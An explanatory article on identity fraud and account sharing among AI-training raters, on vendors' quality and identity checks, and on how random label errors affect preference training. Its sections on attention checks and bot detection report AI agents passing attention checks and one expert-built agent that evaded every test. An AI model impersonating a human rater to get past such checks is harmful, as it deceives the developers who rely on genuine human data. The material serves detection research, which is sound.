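Outlier and similar companies hire worldwide and pay what is customary in each country. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) reports that raters in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour on Remotasks, Scale's older platform. Pay for the Kenyans Dzieza interviewed had fallen to between $1 and $3 an hour by early 2023. A Scale spokesperson told him that the company considers the skills required and the regional cost of living, among other things, to make pay fair and competitive.

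If an account pays $w$ an hour, a hired worker who receives a share $s$ of the earnings and could otherwise make $l$ an hour gains from the deal when

$$s \times w > l$$

In December 2024, Outlier's starting rate for a man in Brighton was $15 an hour, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. If he hired someone to work on his account for 40% of the pay, that worker would make $6 an hour, twice the highest Kenyan rate that Dzieza found, and he would keep $9 an hour without working. A worker who earns $3 an hour at home would make more with any share above 20%.

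The real gain may be much smaller, because a lot of the time people spend on Outlier is unpaid. One worker in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that they made about $7 an hour, counting time spent in training and meetings, and one in Portugal said about $4. Forty percent of $7 is $2.80, no better than the Kenyan rates, although those rates may also leave out unpaid hours.

Some people want a foreign account mainly because it gives them access to tasks they can't get in their own country. Workers told Dzieza that they had bought fake IDs and rented proxies, services that hide a computer's real location, to appear to be in Singapore, the Netherlands or Mississippi. One Kenyan doubled his pay rate by doing tasks meant for Malaysia, so an account doesn't have to be Western to pay better. The people who later spoke to AlgorithmWatch used residential proxies, which make a connection look as if it comes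 from a private home.

### The closure of Remotasks in Kenya

Remotasks closed in Kenya in March 2024. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email telling workers that operations in their location would end on 8 March. The email gave no specific reasons but promised payment for completed work.

Some workers had already lost access to their earnings. Okinyi (2024), who had worked for Remotasks, writes in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that the payment service AirTM began investigating money from the platform in December 2023. AirTM later froze workers' accounts, claiming that the workers had obtained the money improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. The workers Okinyi interviewed say they had earned it. Remotasks told CBS News that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

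Scale may have closed the platform because of fraud. That would fit AirTM's investigation and the memos from Bulba Experts that named Kenya as a source of spam. But the closure also came just as workers were starting to complain publicly.

Whatever the reason, it probably increased demand for foreign accounts and may have pushed some honest workers into fraud, even if Scale meant to stop it. Thousands of people who knew how to do the work could no longer do it under their own names. According to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site amid reports*, the platform had been popular among young Kenyans without jobs. For someone with no other income, $l$ is close to zero, so even a small share of a Canadian's earnings is attractive.

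The trade existed before the closure, as Dzieza had described it nine months earlier. Kenyan taskers' queues had often been empty since late 2022, as work moved to Nepal, India and the Philippines.

### Two undercover experiments

In the first experiment, Bird and Schepers used the name Bartolome and a Spanish phone number to join a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Its organizer, who had a Kenyan number, claimed to have verified Outlier accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A man calling himself Felix wanted Bartolome's personal details to open a Spanish account. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so they never found out whether the account would have passed its identity check.

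Bartolome then tried to buy an account from a man called Rehan, who wanted $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Rehan took the $70, asked for another $30, received it, and demanded $50 more. The reporters refused and never got the account. The original $70 price was suspicious because two hours' work would have covered it. A seller with a genuine account could have earned more by hiring someone to use it, unless he expected Outlier to block it almost immediately.

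For the second experiment, the reporters posed as Tudor, a Romanian who offered 40% of his account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. A man in India instead offered him an Indian Outlier account for $25. The other six people Tudor spoke to were all from Kenya, which AlgorithmWatch suggests may be a result of the closure. Six replies to one Facebook post are weak evidence of that, because the group may have had many Kenyan members.

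Two of the six offered some evidence that they had worked on other people's accounts. Victor showed Tudor a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, for 50% of the earnings. Jonathan, a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, sent images showing project names, dates and the Italian address he used to connect. But the reporters didn't watch either man do a task, and people can fake screenshots.

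A third man, Mugo, said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which is unlikely because Remotasks had left Kenya. If the 40 accounts existed, one person had managed to collect that many, but Outlier had also found them. It isn't clear how much work was submitted through them before Outlier blocked them.

These claims are unverified, and the people making them had reason to exaggerate because they were looking for customers or work. AlgorithmWatch suspects that some of these people belong to criminal networks. Rehan's swindle and another member's invitation to join a credit card fraud show that criminals use the group, but not that an organized network runs the trade.

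### How common it is

After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Business Insider investigated the trade and found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it.

The number of groups doesn't show how many accounts are in use, because many members may be swindlers or their targets. Felix's claimed ten accounts a day would come to 3,650 a year, or about 0.4% of the 900,000 experts Outlier advertises. People using bought accounts could do a larger share of the work, since many of those experts seem to be idle and Felix is only one seller. The share could also be close to zero if Outlier blocks most of his accounts before they are used for any work.

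AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson didn't answer directly. The company said that every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work, that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud, and that it promptly investigates flagged accounts. Because verification happens before the first task, it can't establish who uses the account later, so monitoring and investigations matter more for detecting account sharing.

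An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said it had begun banning significantly more people and investigating the Facebook groups. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier's tracking and biometric checks, and that Scale rejected the allegations.

Bans can also catch people who do their own work. Remotasks banned Dzieza and took his earnings of about $1.50, probably because he had hidden his location to see what workers in other countries saw. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended his account for an unspecified breach while he was waiting to be paid.

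### Shared accounts in other gig work

Workers used false identities on online work platforms before chatbots existed. Grohmann, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied workers who faked their identities on Mechanical Turk and wrote that they sometimes "have to" deceive the platform. Account sharing has been common in online gig work around the world, according to AlgorithmWatch, and family members may take turns on one account. An expert told the reporters that people in South America also exchange accounts and may sell a valuable one to pay off debts.

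Drivers and couriers also rent accounts. Fortune (2025) covered an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, into Facebook groups that traded Uber and DoorDash accounts. A rented courier account can put customers at risk, but they can see whether the right meal has arrived. A developer that pays for the opinion of someone in Spain can't tell from the rating whether it came from someone there.

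### What a false identity does to the data

The damage depends on whether the task requires someone from a particular place. An algebra proof is equally correct whether its author is in Nairobi or Rome. But a developer may want to know which of two replies sounds more natural to Italians, or whether Spaniards find a joke offensive, and someone from another country may answer sincerely but wrongly.

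Dzieza describes one case in which location may have mattered. Google had workers in India label the emotions in Reddit posts, and staff at Surge AI, a data vendor, later judged 30% of the labels to be wrong. For example, the workers had classified the sarcastic post "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge has a commercial reason to criticize cheap labeling, and Google had also removed the posts' context, which would make sarcasm hard for workers in any country to recognize. The case is a reason to think that location can affect labels, but it isn't evidence of damage from account sharing, because nobody lied about their location.

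False locations also make countries look more alike than they are. Suppose a share $p$ of people in Spain would choose answer A, a share $q$ of people in Kenya would do so, and Kenyans secretly provide a fraction $f$ of the "Spanish" ratings. The developer then records

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

as the Spanish share. If 70% of Spaniards and 40% of Kenyans would choose A, and 20% of the Spanish ratings are false, the recorded figure is 64%. A real difference of 30 percentage points between the countries has become 24. More ratings from the same accounts won't correct this, because they contain the same mixture.

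The developer also loses information if several people use one account. Some raters are more generous than others, so a developer may compare each rating with that rater's average. Suppose the account's owner gives answers an average of 5 out of 7, a hired worker averages 3, and each does half the tasks. The account then averages 4, so a 4 from either person looks ordinary, even though the owner liked the answer less than usual and the worker liked it more than usual.

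Account sharing makes accuracy records unreliable too. If the owner gets 180 out of 200 test questions right and then hands the account to someone who gets 30 out of 50, the account's overall accuracy is still 84%. A vendor that looks only at this figure might keep giving the account difficult work.

One person can also use several accounts, as a Kenyan worker told Dzieza he did. Developers sometimes ask three people the same question and take the majority answer. If each has a 75% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if one person controls two of the three accounts and gives the same answer on both, that answer always wins, and accuracy falls to 75%. The three accounts also agree more often than three independent people would, which a developer could mistake for a sign of quality.

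This is unlikely to matter much on a large project, but small specialist projects are much more vulnerable. If one person has five of 2,000 accounts and the vendor assigns work at random, two or more of those accounts will be among the three assigned to a question about once in 67,000 questions. With five of 20 accounts, it happens about once in seven.

### Skilled workers on someone else's account

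A hired worker may well be better at the job than the account's owner. Data labelers earn little for their level of education and mostly live in low-wage countries, according to Casilli's research, as reported by AFP (2025). Remotasks had trained many people in Kenya. According to Dzieza, one man who ran its courses in Nairobi produced hundreds of graduates. An owner in Canada might have less experience and less interest in the work than the person they hire.

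The owner also has a financial reason to choose someone competent, because a suspended account earns nothing. Victor told Tudor that Outlier suspended many accounts for poor work, and that quality was the key to keeping one. But the threat of suspension gives people a reason to do well only on what the vendor checks. The Kenyan with several accounts told Dzieza that he got high marks for quality by using ChatGPT, which let him finish $10 tasks in minutes. When they spoke, he was having it rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. Someone who expects to lose an account soon might also rush to earn as much as possible first.

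Identity fraud and poor work are therefore separate faults. If Jonathan solved mathematics problems correctly on an Italian account, the developer still got useful data. A verified Italian who clicks at random gives it useless data, so a vendor that reliably confirmed everyone's identity would still have to check their work. Good work also wouldn't prove that a rater was Italian. On specialist projects, someone using a shared account can also be credited with the owner's degree, which would lead to the same problem of false expertise as on Bulba Experts.

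### The hidden part of the chain

AlgorithmWatch calls account sharing "chain lengthening", because it adds people below the vendor who don't appear in any contract. If Mugo's description of his team is true, a developer's task could pass through Scale to an account's nominal owner, then to Mugo, then to the person who did the work. That person might see confidential material without having signed Outlier's nondisclosure agreement.

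Differences in pay and access between countries drive the trade more than subcontracting does. A developer that hired remote raters itself and set their pay by country would create the same incentive to borrow an identity. Prolific accounts are also for sale, even though that platform has few intermediaries. Equal pay for equal work would remove much of the incentive, but people in countries where no tasks are offered would still want access.

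Impostors could still be harder to notice when workers are distant from the developer. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, some raters had video calls with a researcher. Someone hired to impersonate an Italian might struggle in a five-minute call about Italian usage. By contrast, an Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch that the company strictly forbids workers even to discuss who the client might be.

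## How vendors check who did the work and how well

A vendor with hundreds of thousands of raters can't video call each one, so it combines several cheaper checks. Some test the quality of the work, and others verify who is doing it.

### Gold tasks

A gold task has a known answer, and the vendor mixes it unmarked into the ordinary work. Raters who keep getting gold tasks wrong are probably careless or don't know the subject. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdwork platform. New workers took a quiz of ten gold tasks, and each later page of ten tasks contained one gold task. Workers counted as trusted if they got at least 70% of the gold tasks right.

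Luck strongly affects who passes a ten-question quiz. If each question has two choices and the pass mark is seven, someone who clicks at random has a 17% chance of passing, and a good rater who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of failing. With the same 70% pass mark over 50 gold tasks, these chances fall to about 0.3% and 3%. But with one gold task per page of ten, a rater would have to complete 400 more tasks after the quiz to reach 50.

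Using more gold tasks raises the cost of labeling because they take up annotators' time without producing new labels. According to its engineering blog post *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the medical AI company Qure.ai hides three gold tasks in every batch of 30 audio recordings, which is a tenth of its annotators' work.

Gold tasks are harder to make for preference ratings, because honest people can disagree about which answer is better. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, the company used tasks on which its trusted labelers agreed. This favored clear-cut cases, and Scale acknowledges that the tasks no longer represented the real work. It accepted this because it only wanted to remove malicious and unqualified labelers. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot would probably pass this test, since chatbots are most likely to be right on clear-cut cases.

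Workers can also learn to recognize gold tasks. Platforms have to reuse these tasks because they are expensive to write, and *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) points out that workers can identify the repeated ones by comparing tasks with each other. Checco and colleagues simulated this using records from a real job with 230 workers. On average, the workers could have ignored half the questions and stayed above the 70% mark. But the simulation assumed that all 230 cooperated, and the researchers expect that if only one in ten did, the group would save almost no time. Gold tasks are also harder to recognize when the platform has more of them.

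Written work, such as a rubric, may not have a single right answer. Researchers consulted for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) said that such work may need manual checks.

### Repeated ratings and agreement

If there are no known answers, the vendor can give the same item to several raters and measure how often they agree. Suppose two raters work independently on a two-way choice, and each is right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

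$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Two workers who independently answer yes-or-no questions, each correctly 80% of the time, agree on 68% of items. If both instead paste answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, they agree on every item but are no more accurate.

A buyer who assumed that the raters were independent would badly overestimate the second pair. If two equally good raters agree at a rate of $A$ and do better than guessing, the accuracy of each is

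$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

This correctly gives 80% for the independent pair, but 100% for the pair who copied. For InstructGPT's screened raters, who agreed about 73% of the time, it gives about 84%. That figure is meaningful only if every comparison has a right answer, which is doubtful for preferences.

Agreement between annotators still helps find people who click at random, because on a two-way choice they agree with everyone else only about half the time. But Qure.ai's post warns that with three annotators, "a shared mistake is invisible". Three ratings per item also cost three times as much as one.

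### Estimating each rater's accuracy with Dawid–Skene

Simple agreement treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the right answers and each rater's reliability together. *ARTICLE* (2024) describes its starting assumption as a hidden error rate for each rater. For a choice between A and B, the method works like this:

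1. Guess the right answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate two rates for each rater: how often they choose A when A is right, and how often they choose B when B is right.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change.

In step 3, with three raters, the probability that answer $k$ is right is proportional to

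$$\pi_k \times c_{1k} \times c_{2k} \times c_{3k}$$

$\pi_k$ is the share of items whose right answer is $k$, and $c_{1k}$ is the chance that the first rater would have answered as they did if $k$ were right. The other two terms are the same chance for the second and third raters.

Suppose A and B are equally common. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two raters, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If we leave out the equal $\pi_k$ terms, A gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B, even though most of the raters chose B.

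*CROWDLAB* (2022) scores each rater by averaging the two rates from step 2. This exposes someone who always clicks A. If A is right on 80% of items, that person is right 80% of the time, but their two rates are 100% when A is right and 0% when it isn't, so their score is only 50%.

Dawid–Skene treats all items as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty but assigns each rater a single level of ability. GLAD therefore can't represent a rater who makes one kind of mistake more often than another.

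Copying is a more serious problem, because Dawid–Skene assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose three of five raters paste the same chatbot's answers, and the chatbot and the two honest raters are each right 80% of the time. The majority vote in step 1 is always the chatbot's answer, so in step 2 the copiers appear 100% accurate and the honest raters only 68%. Repeating the steps reinforces the error, and the vendor might dismiss the two honest raters.

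Known answers can help prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the process from 400 human labels instead of a majority vote. In the example above, enough gold tasks would show that all five raters were about equally accurate, but not who had copied. They also wouldn't fix another weakness of the method when raters judge preferences, where a sincere but unusual taste looks like a mistake.

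### Timing and attention checks

Vendors can use response times to identify people who submit a rating before they could have read the answers. This check misses anyone who waits before clicking, and it can wrongly flag a practiced rater who works fast.

An attention check is an instruction hidden among ordinary questions, such as one to select "strongly agree". Researchers designed these checks to catch people who weren't reading, but AI agents, which can operate a website without a person, read everything. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Panda, Chona and colleagues built agents from small, freely available models and ran them 600 times on a test survey. The agents passed every attention check on the survey's text and image pages.

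*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared several defenses for the research platform Prolific. Five AI agents each completed a survey 25 times, and 125 people completed it.

| Check | AI agents caught | People who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 85% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 69% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
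| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Prolific's own bot check | 100% | 100% |

*Brief Commentary* tested 526 agents and 1,007 people and found that traditional attention checks caught 2.3% of the agents, while visual traps caught 97.1%. Most of the agents' failures on attention checks came from one agent that Prolific had built. Fourteen percent of the people also failed attention checks, so a vendor that dismissed raters after a single failure would lose many honest ones.

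The perfect score for Prolific's own check calls for some caution because Prolific sells the check. Prolific also chose people with the highest approval ratings for the test, so the result doesn't show how often the check flags unusual but honest people. The 125 automated responses came from only five agents, which makes them weaker evidence than responses from 125 different agents. CloudResearch, a competitor, makes a similar claim in a white paper on its own survey software, which it says caught every agent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of people.

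Independent results are more mixed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom researchers watched in person. Only five tests were effective, and several others caught almost no agents or failed many real people. Together, the five effective tests caught every commercial agent working alone with simple instructions, as well as six agents designed to avoid detection by outside experts who had not seen the survey.

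A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practice on them, built an agent whose final version was never caught. The researchers consider this a small threat to surveys because the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Commercial rating work can pay much more, such as the $50 an hour that the Project Lily rater reported. The agent cost about $17 an hour to run, so a similar one could be profitable at that rate if it did the work well enough to keep the job.

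A rater can also cheat without an agent by reading the task and asking a chatbot which answer is better. The researchers say their tests may miss this kind of help. When a person assisted one of the commercial agents, the tests caught it only two-thirds of the time.

### Identity and liveness checks

At least two platforms for AI training work use Persona, which verifies identities for other businesses. Alignerr users submit a government ID and a recent selfie, according to *Persona Identity Verification*. *Account Verification Guidelines*, from another annotation platform, describes a stricter procedure. Users must photograph both sides of the original document on the spot and can't upload a saved picture. They then look into the camera and move their head from side to side, a liveness check meant to establish that a real person is present and not a photograph. If the system later flags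 the account, the user may have to verify again.

These steps should stop someone who has only a picture of a stolen passport. They do much less against account sharing, because the real owner can pass every step and then hand over the password. It isn't clear how often these platforms accept an impostor or reject a real owner.

A face scan at a random moment during work would be harder to pass, because the account's owner would have to be available. If a vendor asked for a scan in 2% of sessions, someone using another person's account would have a 64% chance of facing at least one in 50 sessions. More frequent scans would catch people sooner, but would also interrupt honest raters more often and collect more images of their faces.

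### Device and network signals

Vendors can look for accounts whose location or device doesn't fit the owner. Outlier checks for commercial VPNs, according to AlgorithmWatch, but residential proxies can get around the check. Mugo, who claimed that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, was sure his proxies weren't the reason. If he was right, Outlier detected the accounts some other way. The company mentions "real-time behavioral signals" but doesn't explain them.

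Mouse movements may help vendors tell people from AI agents. In Gordon's test, people averaged 85 movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. However, the threshold would have to be different for every survey, and mouse tracking can't detect a person using someone else's account, such as a man in Nairobi working on an Italian's.

Honest people can also trigger these signals. Flatmates who both rate chatbot answers may share an internet address. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* tells researchers not to use its bot checks when participants need accessibility tools. It also advises against its separate check for chatbot-written text when a task requires outside research, because copying and switching tabs are then part of the job. A rater who looks up a chatbot's claims would do the same.

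### AI-text detectors

Even a good detector can wrongly flag many people when most of them are honest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of chatbot-written work and wrongly flags 5% of honest work, and a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 submissions. The detector flags 90 of the chatbot's submissions and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong. If a chatbot wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

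The share of a check's flags that are correct depends on how common chatbot use is in the responses tested. Prolific's *What is an authenticity check?* reports that 98.7% of the flags from its check on written answers are correct, and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. If a chatbot wrote half of the test responses, these figures imply that the check caught only about 46% of them. If a chatbot wrote just 10%, even a check that caught every one, with the same 0.6% error rate on genuine responses, would be right in about 95% of its flags, not 98.7%. That's still very good, but Prolific's figures come from internal testing.

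Prolific's check tracks what people do while they write, such as pasting and switching tabs. Detecting AI use from the text alone is harder. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six existing detectors on answers to three surveys from before 2020, which people must have written, and on AI versions of those answers. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

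Detectors scored as high as 0.93 when a model wrote an answer from the question alone, but none scored above 0.74 when the model only polished a person's own answer. Detection was hardest when an agent completed the whole survey in the style of a particular real respondent. In that case, the average score was 0.61 even with the best detector chosen for each test.

These detectors caught only 12% of the agent's surveys when the threshold was set to flag 5% of human respondents. If agents completed 10% of all surveys, about four in five flagged surveys would have been completed by humans.

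Wang and colleagues did better by comparing all of a respondent's answers. People sometimes wrote only one or two words and skipped optional questions, while the agent filled in more of the survey and wrote answers similar in length to one another. The researchers compared four such habits with those of five respondents known to be human. This caught 27.7% of the surveys the agent completed, at the same 5% false alarm rate, though it did worse than the existing detectors on one of the three surveys tested. The method needs several written answers from each person, so it might suit raters who write critiques but can't be used on single clicks.

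Veselovsky and colleagues point out that disabling copying and pasting to prevent chatbot use removes one of the best signs of it. They also found 31 workers who admitted using a chatbot although neither the classifier nor the other warning signs had flagged them, so it can be worth asking workers directly.

### Human reviewers

A reviewer can notice things that automated checks miss, such as an explanation that doesn't match its rating. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect SoftwareEngineering Surveys* (2025) concludes that AI-text detectors, which give only probabilities, can't fully replace a reviewer's judgment. The OpenAI contractors' guidelines ban detectors altogether.

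Reviewers see only part of the work. Suppose a rater uses a chatbot to write 20 of 200 explanations. A reviewer who reads ten at random and recognizes chatbot writing half the time has about a 40% chance of catching the rater. Reading 50 raises the chance to over 90% but takes five times as long.

Work on difficult subjects is also hard to check. Scale AI's *Building Autoraters for Expert-Level Reasoning Data* claims that adding AI graders to its human review can help it detect four times as many wrong answers in its most advanced dataset. If so, the human reviewers alone had been finding at most a quarter of the wrong answers. Scale's later *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes a system of AI agents that checks the "integrity and authenticity" of every contribution.

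AI graders are cheap enough to check everything, but they could make the same mistakes as the chatbots that raters use. If a rater copies a wrong answer from one model, a similar model may approve it. The graders' value also depends on how often they reject correct answers, since an honest expert could lose pay each time.

### Honest workers removed by mistake

Text detectors may be particularly likely to wrongly flag non-native writers. Several of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested rely on how predictable the wording is. Someone writing in a second language may stick to common words and textbook phrases, which could make their text predictable enough to be flagged. A vendor would have to measure the size of this effect on its own raters, for example with text they wrote under supervision.

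A detector's average error rate can hide a higher rate for non-native writers. If they make up a fifth of a vendor's honest raters, and the detector wrongly flags 13% of them and 3% of the others, the overall error rate is only 5%. More than half of the people wrongly flagged are still non-native writers.

It also isn't always clear what counts as honest work. A rater may choose an answer carefully, explain the choice in imperfect English, and then ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. This may break the project's rules, but the rating is still the rater's own judgment. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether even text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. A vendor that only wants independent ratings could allow help with grammar, while one selling examples of natural human writing would have good reason to forbid it.

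Workers can appeal when Outlier deactivates their accounts. According to Outlier's undated form *Reddit Escalations*, they should email support with details of their situation, wait four days for a review, and then submit the form with their ticket number. They can add a Reddit username so that an employee can contact them. Workers who fail the check in *Account Verification Guidelines* can ask support for another attempt, which the platform grants only in certain situations.

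An appeal is of limited use if reviewers can't reveal why they suspect AI use, as in the guidelines that Cox obtained. A vendor could keep its methods secret and still make appeals fairer by asking a second reviewer to judge the work without knowing the first verdict, or by asking the rater to do a similar task on a video call. This would cost more than an automated email, but it might let the vendor keep an experienced rater it would otherwise have to replace.

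### Who holds the evidence and who pays

A developer that receives only the final labels can't repeat most of these checks.

| Check | What it needs | Can the developer do it with only the final labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold tasks | Items with known answers | Yes, for a whole batch, if it adds its own |
| Agreement | Several separate ratings of the same item | Only if it pays for repeats and receives each one |
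| Dawid–Skene | A consistent code for each rater | No |
| Timing | Start and finish times | No |
| Identity and liveness | Documents and face scans | No |
| Device and network signals | Login and activity records | No |
| AI-text detection | Written explanations | No |
| Human review | The prompts and answers | Yes, by judging a sample again |

The developer's own gold tasks can reveal a bad batch but not who caused it. If the developer adds 200 gold tasks and raters get 80% right, the batch's true accuracy is probably between about 74% and 86%. Without a code for each rater, the developer can't tell whether everyone was slightly careless or a few people clicked at random, so it may have to reject good ratings along with the bad.

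Different companies in the chain may also hold different parts of the evidence. Persona could hold the face scans, a recruiter could know whom it interviewed, and the work platform's operator could have the timings. A suspicious face scan is much more informative alongside a sudden change in the person's working speed, but privacy law limits how freely companies can share such data. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that even checks based on internet addresses need careful evaluation under EU rules.

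A developer could avoid much of this by asking the vendor for a permanent code for each rater, with timings and results on gold tasks but without names or documents. It could then run Dawid–Skene itself and find a dismissed rater's earlier work. It would still have to take the vendor's word that each code belonged to one person.

Without this information, a client's approval is weak evidence that the raters were honest. Partner labs accept 97% of Scale's data on the first pass, according to API Evangelist's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), a summary of Scale's own post. That could mean the data is excellent, or that the labs can't detect its remaining faults.

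Some vendors offer compensation. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that researchers get back twice the cost of a response if an AI agent is detected in their study. This gives Prolific a reason to keep agents out. But the refund is based only on the price of the data, and a developer that has already trained a model on that data may also have to pay to retrain it.

A double refund also discourages a vendor from hiding bad work only if the client is likely to find it. Suppose a vendor discovers a fake rating that it could sell for $5. If it admits the problem and doesn't charge, it earns nothing. If it delivers the rating and the client discovers the fake with probability $d$, it can expect to earn

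$$5 - 10d$$

dollars, which is more than nothing whenever $d$ is below one half. Damage to the vendor's reputation would make hiding the fake less attractive, while a client that sees only final labels will rarely reach even odds of finding it.

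## What random labelling errors do to training

No set of checks catches every bad rating, so some end up in training. If the errors are random and the dataset is large, many ratings can be wrong before the trained model gets much worse.

### The effect of a flipped label

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that random errors then reverse a share $e$ of the recorded choices. A recorded choice for A is either a real choice for A that survived or a real choice for B that an error reversed. The recorded share for A is therefore

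$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If 90% of careful raters prefer A and 20% of labels are wrong, the records show 74% for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which connects such shares to scores, 90% corresponds to a gap of about 2.20 between the two answers and 74% to a gap of about 1.05. The reward model learns less than half of the real gap, but it still puts A first. This holds at any error rate below 50%, because

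$$\text{recorded share} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors shrink the margin of every majority by the same factor, $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate. They don't reverse any majority while $e$ is below 50%, but at 50% every margin is zero and a model can learn nothing from the labels.

Random clicking produces an error rate of half the share of random ratings, because someone who clicks at random still picks the better answer half the time. If 20% of ratings are random clicks, $e$ is only 10%. A contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, and each of those ratings would do about twice as much damage as a random click.

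Random errors distort the scores less evenly than the majorities. With 20% errors, at most 80% of the recorded labels can favour one answer, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 even if the real gap is 5. A reward model trained on these labels therefore understates the difference between a good answer and a terrible one more than the difference between two decent ones.

Random errors also make the gaps between scores inconsistent. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A should lead C by about 4.4. When 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded gaps are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no set of scores fits all three. Two answers that raters never compared directly could end up in the wrong order.

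### How many more ratings a buyer needs

A buyer can make up for random errors with more ratings. Suppose careful raters prefer A only narrowly, by 55% to 45%. The standard error of a share based on $n$ ratings is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 400 ratings to put 55% two standard errors above an even split. With 20% errors the recorded share falls to 53% and the number rises to about 1,100. With 40% errors the recorded share is 51%, and it takes 10,000. For close calls like this one, the number of ratings grows roughly as

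$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

The table shows both effects. The middle columns are for a pair in which 90% of careful raters prefer A.

| Labels flipped | Recorded share for A | Score gap | Ratings needed for a close call, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
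| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 times |

Developers collect one or a few ratings for each of many pairs, rather than thousands of ratings of a single pair. The reward model combines the evidence from similar pairs, and the same arithmetic roughly applies to that combined evidence.

A developer can cheaply make up for a little random clicking by collecting more ratings. If one rating in ten is a random click, it needs about 23% more ratings, which may cost less than catching every careless rater. If half the ratings are random clicks, it needs four times as many as it would with none.

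### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how labelling errors affect the finished model. The Google researchers used T5-Large, a small language model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and give helpful replies in a conversation. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the judge, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled each pair with the judge's choice, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels.

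They trained the small model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge scored the model's answer after this training above its answer before. Below 30% errors, each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of errors could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% errors, training still improved the model somewhat, with a win rate above one half, but at 50% it made the model worse.

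This fits the formula. An error rate of 10% leaves 80% of every majority's margin in place, while raising the rate from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. The datasets were also large, with tens of thousands of prompts and four pairs per prompt. A specialist project with 2,000 comparisons would probably tolerate a smaller share of errors.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how random labelling errors affect reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They randomly flipped some of the labels in four public preference datasets and measured how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

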